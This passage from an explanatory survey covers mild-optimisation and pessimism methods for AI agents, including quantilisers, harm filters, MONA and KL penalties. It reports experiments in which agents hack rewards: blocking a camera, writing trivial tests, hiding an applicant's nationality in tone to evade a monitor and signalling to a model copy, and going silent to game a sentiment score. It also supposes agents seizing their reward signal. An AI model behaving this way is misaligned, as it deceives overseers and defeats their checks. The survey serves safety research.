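Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent should often outperform a human mentor. People miss many patterns that their evidence makes 99% certain, and a 99% pessimistic agent could use them. But the safety guarantee in the example requires far more than 99% pessimism. An agent that ignored every pattern with even a one-in-a-billion chance of being a coincidence would have a much smaller advantage over its mentor.

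The theorems also rest on several assumptions:

- **The truth is on the lists.** The agent gives a positive prior to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. The list of all computable world models would make the first part nearly harmless, but no agent inside the world can run it in full.
- **Real rewards stay above some positive minimum.** Otherwise the agent might never rule out worlds where everything is worth zero, and would keep asking forever.
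- **The agent can recognise the event in principle.** Some program must be able to decide from the history and the next action whether the event occurs, within limits on time and memory.
- **Computation is unlimited.** The method updates and plans with an enormous number of world models.

The performance results also give no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter know of no such bound for agents in general environments, where one early mistake can be irreversible.

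In the interview, Cohen said he had tried to build a practical version with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives predictions with error ranges, but struggled to make it run efficiently. He also recommended RAMBO-RL, an offline method by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes that adjusts a world model to predict worse results for the current policy while still fitting the recorded data. It applies worst-case planning to neural networks, but lacks the lifetime guarantee. Cohen and others have also adapted pessimism to imitation, with a learner that asks for help when it is unsure what a trusted policy would do.

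### Bounding the probability of harm

A filter outside the agent can also use worst-case reasoning to screen the agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors consider a set of hypotheses, one of which is correct, without knowing which one. The highest estimate of harm from any hypothesis in the set is never lower than the correct hypothesis's estimate, but the filter must select which hypotheses are plausible enough to include.

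If observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the filter can use the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.90 and predicts a 5% chance of harm, while another has a posterior of 0.06 and predicts 80%. The products are 0.045 and 0.048, so the filter uses the second hypothesis and treats the action as 80% likely to cause harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis gets nearly all the posterior probability. Another hypothesis can then have a higher product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm, so the filter's estimate is at least as high as the true probability.

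An agent's choices affect what it sees, so its data rarely satisfy that condition. In the general case, the filter uses the rule mentioned earlier and takes the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses it keeps. A stricter version ranks hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step.

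As with the two readings of a signal, one hypothesis may predict when harm occurs, and another when somebody records harm. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works, so the evidence favours neither. If the recording fails, the evidence favours the second. With a small enough α, the filter keeps both hypotheses. If the first counts tampering with the records as harm, the filter can block the first attempt to tamper.

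Bengio and co-authors tested their filters on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely rules for the payouts, one of which was true, and each of the 10,000 runs lasted at most 25 steps. With α near zero, the filter rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near one, the agent often died. At values in between, the filter did about as well as one that averaged the predicted probabilities of harm. A guarantee with 99% confidence needs an α below about one in 100,000, which is in the range where the filter is overcautious.

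Even a perfect estimate doesn't make a run safe if the threshold is too high. A filter that knew the true rule but allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion still let the agent die often. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be 93%.

Bengio's organisation LawZero is trying to turn this approach into a working system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), he launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and Scientist AI was still under construction. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (July 2026) reported on LawZero's formal safety case for using such an AI to monitor other models and block their actions.

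A system that only estimates probabilities doesn't search for plans, so it doesn't seek out errors in its own world model, but the agent it monitors may still find them. If the system wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 independent harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and co-authors list this as an open problem because an agent may learn to find loopholes in whatever estimates the risk.

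## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

The designs described so far change how an agent scores its plans, but the agent still chooses the plan with the highest score. An agent can instead keep the same scores and select less strictly, which helps when the largest errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring plans. In the earlier example of a 10-point error on one plan in a thousand, an agent that accepted any plan with a proxy reward above 2 would have done well without knowing which plans its goal model overrated. An agent that required at least 4 would have chosen an overrated plan almost every time. However, the agent sees only the proxy reward, so it needs some other way to set the threshold.

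### Sampling from the best of a trusted policy

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantiliser in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the paper with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market. If the goal leaves out market crashes, an agent that maximises profit has no reason to avoid causing one.

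A quantiliser needs a trusted policy and a fraction q. It does the following:

1. It ranks the plans that the trusted policy might produce by their proxy reward.
2. It keeps the best plans, down to the point where they make up a share q of the trusted policy's probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the trusted policy would choose each.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the trusted policy. As q approaches zero, it picks the best plan that the trusted policy could produce.

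Let p(a) be the probability that the trusted policy chooses plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser does. The quantiliser drops some plans and multiplies the probabilities of the others by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every plan. If c(a) is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

The right-hand side is 1/q times the trusted policy's expected harm. The agent doesn't need to know c, so the guarantee covers kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

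Suppose the tidying robot's trusted policy is that of a professional cleaner, who would replace the desk of the owner's late father on one evening in a million. With q = 0.01, the robot will replace the desk on at most one evening in ten thousand, however highly its goal model rates the drawers. A robot that averaged over its two candidate goals replaced it every time. Losing the desk counts as 1,000 points, so the expected loss with q = 0.01 is at most 0.1 points per evening.

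A quantiliser achieves the highest expected proxy reward of any rule that gives the same guarantee for every kind of harm. If only one plan were harmful, a rule with this guarantee could choose it at most 1/q times as often as the trusted policy does. Any plan could be the harmful one, so this cap applies to all of them. A rule therefore maximises expected proxy reward by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring plans to the cap until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantiliser does.

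If scores follow a normal distribution, reducing q soon adds little to the score compared with how much it weakens the limit on harm. The top 1% of plans score 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the top millionth score 4.95. Reducing q from 0.01 to one in a million therefore less than doubles the gain in score, but makes the limit on harm 10,000 times weaker.

Best-of-n sampling offers a similar guarantee. If an agent draws 100 plans from the trusted policy and carries out the best, it is at most 100 times as likely as the trusted policy to carry out any given plan, because it can only choose a plan that appears in the draw. This limit is only useful if the trusted policy rarely does harm. Yu and colleagues' tests used 512 samples, and a limit of 512 times the original error rate rules out nothing if the language model often makes mistakes.

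### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

A trusted policy may do hidden good as well as hidden harm, and a quantiliser can lose the good while increasing the harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out how much this matters. The true reward is the proxy plus an implicit reward that the designer left out. If the trusted policy's average implicit reward is at least −k, and no plan has an implicit reward above c, then

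quantiliser's expected implicit reward ≥ −k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With q = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the limit is −1 if hidden effects can only be harmful (c = 0), and −10 if they can also be worth up to 1 point. Large hidden harms and benefits might cancel out in ordinary behaviour, but the proxy gives the agent no reason to keep the benefits. If hidden effects are unbounded in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms are bounded but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantiliser in between.

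The guarantee also covers only a single choice. Suppose an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1 and its score is their sum, while the trusted policy picks both at random. Harm occurs only if both numbers are above 0.875, so the trusted policy does harm one time in 64. If the agent quantilises the pair with q = 1/8, it picks at random among pairs that add up to at least 1.5 and does harm one time in eight. If it quantilises each number separately with the same q, both numbers are always above 0.875 and it does harm every time.

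Over N separate choices, a harmful combination can become up to (1/q)^N times as likely as under the trusted policy. This doesn't matter if each choice does its own harm and the harms add up, because the total is still at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. But harm often comes from a combination. On an ordinary day, a cleaner might empty a drawer, move a desk into the hall or call a removal firm, but doing all three gets rid of the desk.

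A robot can restore the original limit by quantilising whole plans, but this raises its score less. If a plan has 100 steps whose scores vary independently, the gain is only a tenth of what the robot would get by quantilising each step with the same q. A later extension instead penalises the agent for entering any situation much more often than the trusted policy would. A computer can find the best policy of this kind efficiently, but the method again assumes that harms add up.

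Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recorded games by human players as the trusted policy. The quantilisers learned to imitate the games with the highest proxy reward. For comparison, Carey trained one agent to imitate all the games and another to maximise the proxy reward.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the maximiser did | Quantilisers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
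| Mountain Car: reach the finish line quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: travel forward without falling | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better with q = 0.01, about the same with larger q |
| Video Pinball: score without trapping the ball | The game's score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

Quantilisers got a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks, but beat plain imitation in only one. Video Pinball was also the only task to which the guarantee applied, because the implicit reward there could never be positive. A lack of data may have been one problem, since the best 1% of the 380 pinball games is only about four games, compared with about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper games. Carey also points out that a trained quantiliser only approximates the distribution that the theorem describes.

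### Stopping before the true reward falls

An agent that improves its policy gradually could stop partway. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when it should stop. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the matching reward. If we treat each list as a point in space, the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in which return increases.

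From a point inside this shape, the proxy rises fastest along a straight path in the proxy's direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a wall, it has to turn and follow the wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further wall forces another turn, with the same risk. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, so a fall in true reward becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

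A two-dimensional example shows the same effect. The robot has 12 units of battery charge. Shelving a book takes 2 units and hiding one takes 1. The proxy gives 1 point for every book out of sight, while the owner gains 3 points for each shelved book and loses 1 for each hidden book. At first the robot shelves and hides books in equal numbers, since both earn the same proxy reward. When the battery runs out, it has shelved four books and hidden four, so the proxy and the true reward are both 8. The robot can now raise the proxy only by shelving one book fewer and hiding two more. Each such swap adds 1 to the proxy but takes 5 from the true reward. After four swaps, the robot has hidden all 12 books, with a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of −12.

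The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A step at an angle φ to the proxy can lower the true reward only if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. The agent should therefore stop when

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy reward vector

In the example, θ is about 63 degrees, so the right-hand side is about 1.26. The proxy rises by 1.41 for each unit of distance at first but only by 0.45 along the wall, so the agent stops with a true reward of 8. A designer who wrongly thought the angle was less than 18 degrees would let the agent continue to a true reward of −12.

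Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated problems, with random pairs of proxy and true rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward function within the allowed angle would decrease, even if almost all the others would still increase.

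Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the limit on the angle from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward. But Skalse and Abate showed that a slightly wrong assumption can leave an inferred reward far from the true one, so trusting the learning method may produce a limit that is much too small.

A planner that compares finished plans doesn't move along a path, so it has no natural place to stop. For such planners, Karwowski and colleagues give a second method, which directly finds the policy with the best worst-case return over all possible true rewards within the angle.

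### Aiming for enough

A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose score reaches a target. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops a related kind of agent that aims for a target expected reward and has no reason to exceed it. Suppose the target is 10, and one action has an expected return of 6 while another has 14. The agent can meet the target on average by tossing a coin to choose between them, then aiming for 6 or 14 in the steps that follow.

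Stopping short of the maximum makes sense only if the true reward tends to fall near the top. The project examined when this happens with a model of an agent that shops for a household. Good j has a true weight cⱼ, and the agent spends a share fⱼ of the budget on it. Leaving out a term that depends only on prices and the budget, the household's reward is

Σⱼ cⱼ log fⱼ

The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its weight. An agent with the wrong weights follows the wrong proportions, and the household loses

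C × KL(true proportions ‖ agent's proportions)

where C is the sum of the true weights. With two equally important goods and C = 1, an agent that weights them 9 to 1 loses the household 0.51 points. At 99 to 1 the loss is 1.61. As the weight on one good approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so forgetting something entirely is far worse than misjudging it.

With k goods, the average loss is roughly kσ²e^(η²/2)/2, where σ is the typical error in the logarithm of a weight and η measures how much the true weights differ from one another. Doubling σ quadruples the loss.

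The project then ranked 1,000 random ways of dividing the budget from lowest to highest estimated value. With σ = 1, where weights are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7, average true value rose with rank all the way to the top. Maximising was still the best policy, although it gave less than the agent expected. With σ = 3, where the typical factor is about 20, average true value rose until about the 950th place and then fell sharply, so an agent that always chose the plan at the 95th percentile would have done better than one that chose the top plan. An agent that knew σ and η could maximise safely after a correction like Smith and Winkler's, but an agent that had them wrong might not.

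In a second model, a person ranks 20 example situations, making small mistakes, and the agent fits a reward function to the ranking. In about a quarter of 100 simulations, the situation the agent scored highest among 1,000 new ones was one of the worst 200, compared with a fifth of the time for a random choice. Both models suggest that aiming below the maximum helps when the goal model is poor, but neither shows how an agent could tell that its own goal model is poor enough for this to help.

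### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

A designer can also limit how far ahead optimisation reaches. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits the action only with its own reward and an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later:

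ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards

MONA: reward now + approval now

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where the agent can get a high return only by combining two or more steps. In one test, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect 2 points. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so ordinary training encourages it only because of the reward that follows. With MONA, that later reward doesn't count, and an overseer who sees no good reason to block the camera won't approve of doing so, even if they don't recognise the trick.

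Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

In the grid test, an agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended, while agents that optimised over longer horizons blocked the camera. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise there was still a horizon that avoided the exploit.

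The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the first, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct test cases, however simple. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial test cases that bad code could pass. When trained with MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough test cases.

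In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewrite alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewrite. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not change. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, because in one run the experimenters accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still taught it to hide nationality in its tone.

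MONA stops working if approval depends on results. In a version of the loan test, the experimenters gave each summary the score that a fixed copy of the model earned when it used the summary to make a decision. The model learned to signal the decision to the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action looks sensible without using its results, even though they are the most direct evidence of whether it was.

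This is also where performance suffers. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. Their tests don't measure how much true reward the method loses, because the extra reward that ordinary training earned came from exploits. In January 2025 they considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

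MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as code that stores the expected answers to the tests. If a planning agent submits a whole plan for approval in one step, every exploit in the plan is single-step. The overseer has to divide the plan into pieces small enough to judge, but a harmful plan may consist of pieces that each look reasonable.

### Whether to search for highly rated plans at all

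In 2022 Alex Turner argued that designers should not build agents that aim to find plans an evaluator rates highly. He compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard with a child who wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans more highly if they involve the gym. Eventually he looks for any words or images that would make her give an enormous rating. The second child has no reason to do this, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

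Turner objects that such a design sets two parts of a system against each other: one tries to fool the evaluator and the other tries not to be fooled. The more plans the agent considers, the harder it tests the evaluator. He points out that people usually consider only a few plans, and that their values influence which plans come to mind. An agent that thinks about its own thinking would also want to avoid plans that merely exploit its judgement, since these wouldn't give it what it values. His criticism applies to what an agent is trying to do, and he exempts evaluators that only supply rewards during training.

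Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, replied that giving an agent the right values can go wrong too. A child taught to value hard work might come to value difficulty itself, enrolling in ever harder courses and getting ever worse marks. An agent trained to make diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds if its trainers once rewarded a picture by mistake. A fair comparison has to weigh this risk against the risk that an agent fools its evaluator. The evaluator only needs to be good enough that the agent can't exploit it. Considering three plans instead of a million isn't necessarily safer, because some process had to select those three.

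Turner answered that values don't need to be perfect, because the agent isn't searching for inputs that exploit them. He cares about his brother imperfectly, but he doesn't expect that becoming more intelligent would make him ruin his brother's life. Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that people do talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies, even though they consider few plans. An AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as one. Dai also argued that agents that avoid maximising could lose in competition with agents that don't. Another reply was that if planning works well, people will build planners anyway, so somebody has to find out how to make them safe.

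Turner's argument is persuasive about errors that the agent would recognise as errors, but the robot would not recognise its mistake about the desk. Its goal model assigns more value to drawers than to the desk, so replacing the desk seems to the robot like a good idea. A robot that cared directly about drawers would also replace the desk. If it considered only the plans that ordinary tidying brings to mind, it might never think of doing so, but then its narrow search would be protecting the desk, much as a quantiliser's trusted policy does.

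### Extreme ways of meeting a mild target

Giving an agent a modest target doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. Suppose washing the cups scores 10 points and replacing the desk scores 50. A robot that accepts any plan worth at least 10 may do either. If it has to average exactly 10, it could wash the cups every evening, but it could also replace the desk with a probability of one in five and otherwise do nothing.

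A robot that maximises its chance of reaching the target still has an incentive to keep optimising when the cups are almost certainly clean. It can raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99% by washing them again, or by keeping the owner out of the kitchen. Setting a target for expected reward instead removes this incentive, but it doesn't rule out drastic plans. Turner makes a similar objection to satisficing, since a randomly chosen plan that meets a high target might involve building another, dangerous AI.

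How serious this is depends on where the agent gets its plans. If it draws them from all possible sequences of actions, there is no reason to expect harmful plans to be rare among those that meet the target. If it draws plans from a trusted policy until one meets the target, it is a quantiliser, with q equal to the share of trusted plans that are good enough. Then

chance of a harmful plan ≤ trusted policy's chance of harm / trusted policy's chance of meeting the target

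If the target is 10 points, and the cleaner reaches it on one evening in ten and replaces the desk on one in a million, the robot replaces the desk on at most one evening in 100,000. But if the target is 40 points, still below the maximum of 50, and the cleaner never reaches it by ordinary tidying, replacing the desk is the only plan that qualifies. The robot will keep drawing plans until it finds that one.

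Mild optimisation is therefore safest for tasks that the trusted policy completes fairly often. One critic describes a quantiliser as a perfect optimiser that can use only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its plan. With q = 0.01, that is less than 7 bits, enough to pick the best of about a hundred ordinary attempts. A task that the trusted policy would complete once in a trillion attempts needs about 40 bits, and the guarantee is then useful only if the trusted policy does harm much less often than that.

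## Penalties for departing from trusted behaviour

A quantiliser caps how much more often an agent may choose a plan than its trusted policy does. Training on human feedback usually relies on a softer limit, which lets the agent depart as far as it likes but lowers its score as it does so. The agent maximises

expected proxy reward − λ × KL(agent's policy ‖ trusted policy)

where λ is the price of each nat of divergence. Designers add this penalty to keep the agent where its goal model is reliable. People have mostly rated the kind of thing the trusted policy does, so the goal model has least evidence about plans the trusted policy would almost never produce. Those plans also cost the most KL divergence.

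### What the penalty does to a single plan

Let p(a) be the probability that the trusted policy chooses plan a, and U(a) the plan's proxy reward. The policy with the highest penalised score chooses plan a with probability

p(a) × exp(U(a)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof uses the same algebra as the imagined adversary who tilts an ensemble's scores. The penalised score of any policy equals λ log Z minus λ times its KL divergence from this one, so no policy can do better.

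In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the trusted policy as the prior and exp(U/λ) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best language model would produce only its highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. With the penalty, the model keeps much of its original variety. But the update treats the proxy reward as correct, so a large enough error in it can outweigh any prior.

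Suppose the tidying robot trusts a professional cleaner who would replace the desk with drawers on one evening in a million and do ordinary tidying on the others. The robot's goal model gives ordinary tidying 10 points and replacing the desk 50. If λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the cleaner's behaviour, the odds that the robot replaces the desk are about 0.000001 × exp(40/λ).

| Price per nat, λ | How often the robot replaces the desk |
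|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 2 | 99.8% |

A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would replace the desk on at most 0.01% of evenings, however high that action scored. The KL penalty sets no such limit. If the goal model overrated the drawers at 100 points instead of 50, the robot would replace the desk on more than 98% of evenings, even with λ = 5.

The penalty is also the same for any two plans that the trusted policy is equally likely to choose. *GARDO* (2025) points out that the agent's choice between them then depends only on the proxy reward, so a hack receives no extra penalty if the trusted policy is as likely to choose it as an honest plan.

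### Enormous errors at almost no cost

KL divergence is an average over everything the agent does, so an extreme departure adds little to it if the agent makes it rarely. If the divergence were capped at 1 nat instead of penalised, the robot could replace the desk on about one evening in ten.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy reward has a heavy tail under the trusted policy, then for any reward target and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The tail is heavy if, for example, the trusted policy gets a proxy reward above x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. The policy in their proof matches the trusted policy, except that it makes rewards above some level t more common.

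| Level t | Trusted policy exceeds t | Agent exceeds t | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 1 million | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

In the last row the agent gains a hundred times as much as in the first, with less than a thousandth of the divergence. This cannot happen when rewards are light-tailed. If they are normal with a standard deviation of σ, a policy 0.00005 nats from the trusted one can gain at most 0.01σ. So when the error is heavy-tailed but the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward stays close to the trusted policy's level while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They extend the result to language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends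 only on the finished text.

Their positive result covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of true reward. With such errors, the average true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as λ falls to zero, provided true reward has no upper limit. For example, if true reward and error are normally distributed with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, the best policy raises average true reward by σ_V²/λ and average error by σ_X²/λ, so halving λ doubles both. The robot's plans are still worth less than their scores, but a looser penalty helps its owner.

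The negative result shows that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think a policy trained with a fixed penalty per unit of divergence is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow, which could allow true reward to rise. They are less hopeful about a fixed limit on KL divergence. They imagine an agent that can adjust the quality of its honest work, how often it hacks and how extreme each hack is. Once the proxy reward is large, raising it further by making each hack more extreme and letting quality slip uses less divergence than improving the work.

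A designer can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the proxy reward, but this may introduce another error. For example, an agent that trades shares with capped rewards has no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

To measure the tails of real reward models, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two models, and 16,000 ordinary responses with the larger one. Most of the scores looked light-tailed. The best string from their gradient search was also so improbable that producing it just 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. For these reward models, then, the KL penalty outweighed the gain from the exploit. But the positive result depends on the reward models' errors being independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training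 on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### When the trusted policy is itself a model

So far we have assumed that the agent knows exactly how likely the trusted policy is to choose each plan. In practice, it has a model that learned to imitate people. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to such a model doesn't ensure staying close to how people would behave.

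KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. Training makes the divergence of people from the imitator small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to what people do, but it may also give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the owner would never replace the desk, but after watching her for a thousand evenings the imitator gives replacing it a probability of 0.001. The imitator is still an excellent predictor of her behaviour. Yet a robot that always replaces the desk diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats, although it diverges from the owner by an infinite amount.

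More data would lower that probability in familiar situations. The main theorem concerns unfamiliar ones. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives each a prior of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. Let E be any event that has never happened before, such as the first evening the owner spends abroad. Once E happens, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible expected proxy reward whose total divergence from the imitator is at most

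Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(target) bits

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, and d is a small constant. U is the proxy reward function, and the last term is for a number that fixes how high the policy must score. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people well.
2. Add a few lines, so that it runs unchanged until E happens and afterwards searches for a policy that scores above the target and follows it.
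3. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior is at least 2^−Δ times the old one's.
4. Until E happens the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
5. When E happens, programs that predict a switch to reward-seeking therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total probability. An agent that makes the switch pays at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 20, the switch would use about 14 nats of the agent's budget, and only once, however long the agent acted afterwards. The agent can also imitate people until something unprecedented happens and save its budget for that moment. Simple new events become rarer over time, but very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep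 meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is alarming only if a near-maximal proxy reward is bad for people, for example, if the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. The agent must also be capable enough to find such a policy. No real imitator considers every computable hypothesis, though one that reasons more carefully about what it doesn't know would come closer.

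Using another measure of distance won't necessarily help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, the agent raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected proxy reward, even if it has a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A KL limit at least rules out anything that is impossible under the reference policy.

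### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. The reference policy was also Mixtral.

Language-model training usually penalises divergence at each token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Cohen and colleagues found this penalty hard to set. Either the reward outweighed it once the agent had found a good strategy, or the agent never started learning. They instead limited the total divergence in each conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

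With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted continued silence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing, and it stayed silent only part of the time.

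GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy named first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A policy that always does something the reference does one time in 22,000 diverges from it by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The agent was therefore probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. When they doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat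 agent was silent more often than before. A low average divergence per token is thus no reassurance in a long conversation.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. In it, an agent steers an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, while incurring a small penalty. This doesn't establish that policies with near-maximal reward are simple in general, because the behaviour in this case, silence, is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

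### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The ideal imitator averages over every hypothesis about the owner, weighted by probability, which lets the agent exploit the strange ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that takes a minimum instead, much as the pessimistic agent with a mentor does for world models. It keeps only the most probable hypotheses, using the same cut-off rule as the stricter harm filter of Bengio and co-authors. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person it is imitating.

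| Action | First model of the cleaner | Second model | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the cups | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shelve the books | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Replace the desk | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Ask the cleaner | – | – | 0.10 |

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference for a KL limit, which they describe in their abstract as changing the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true model of the cleaner is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the cleaner does. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the cleaner, so a budget of 10 nats is at least as strict as it would be with the cleaner's own policy as the reference. If the cleaner would never replace the desk, the robot never will. As with the harm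 filter, a low enough cut-off makes it very likely that the true model is kept at every step.

The imitator asks for help less often over time. In a toy example from the 2021 paper, it learned to choose restaurants on behalf of a travel agent with three fussy clients, starting from about half a million models of her taste. Clients left if the choices stopped suiting them. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, on roughly 4% of the requests, and no client left.

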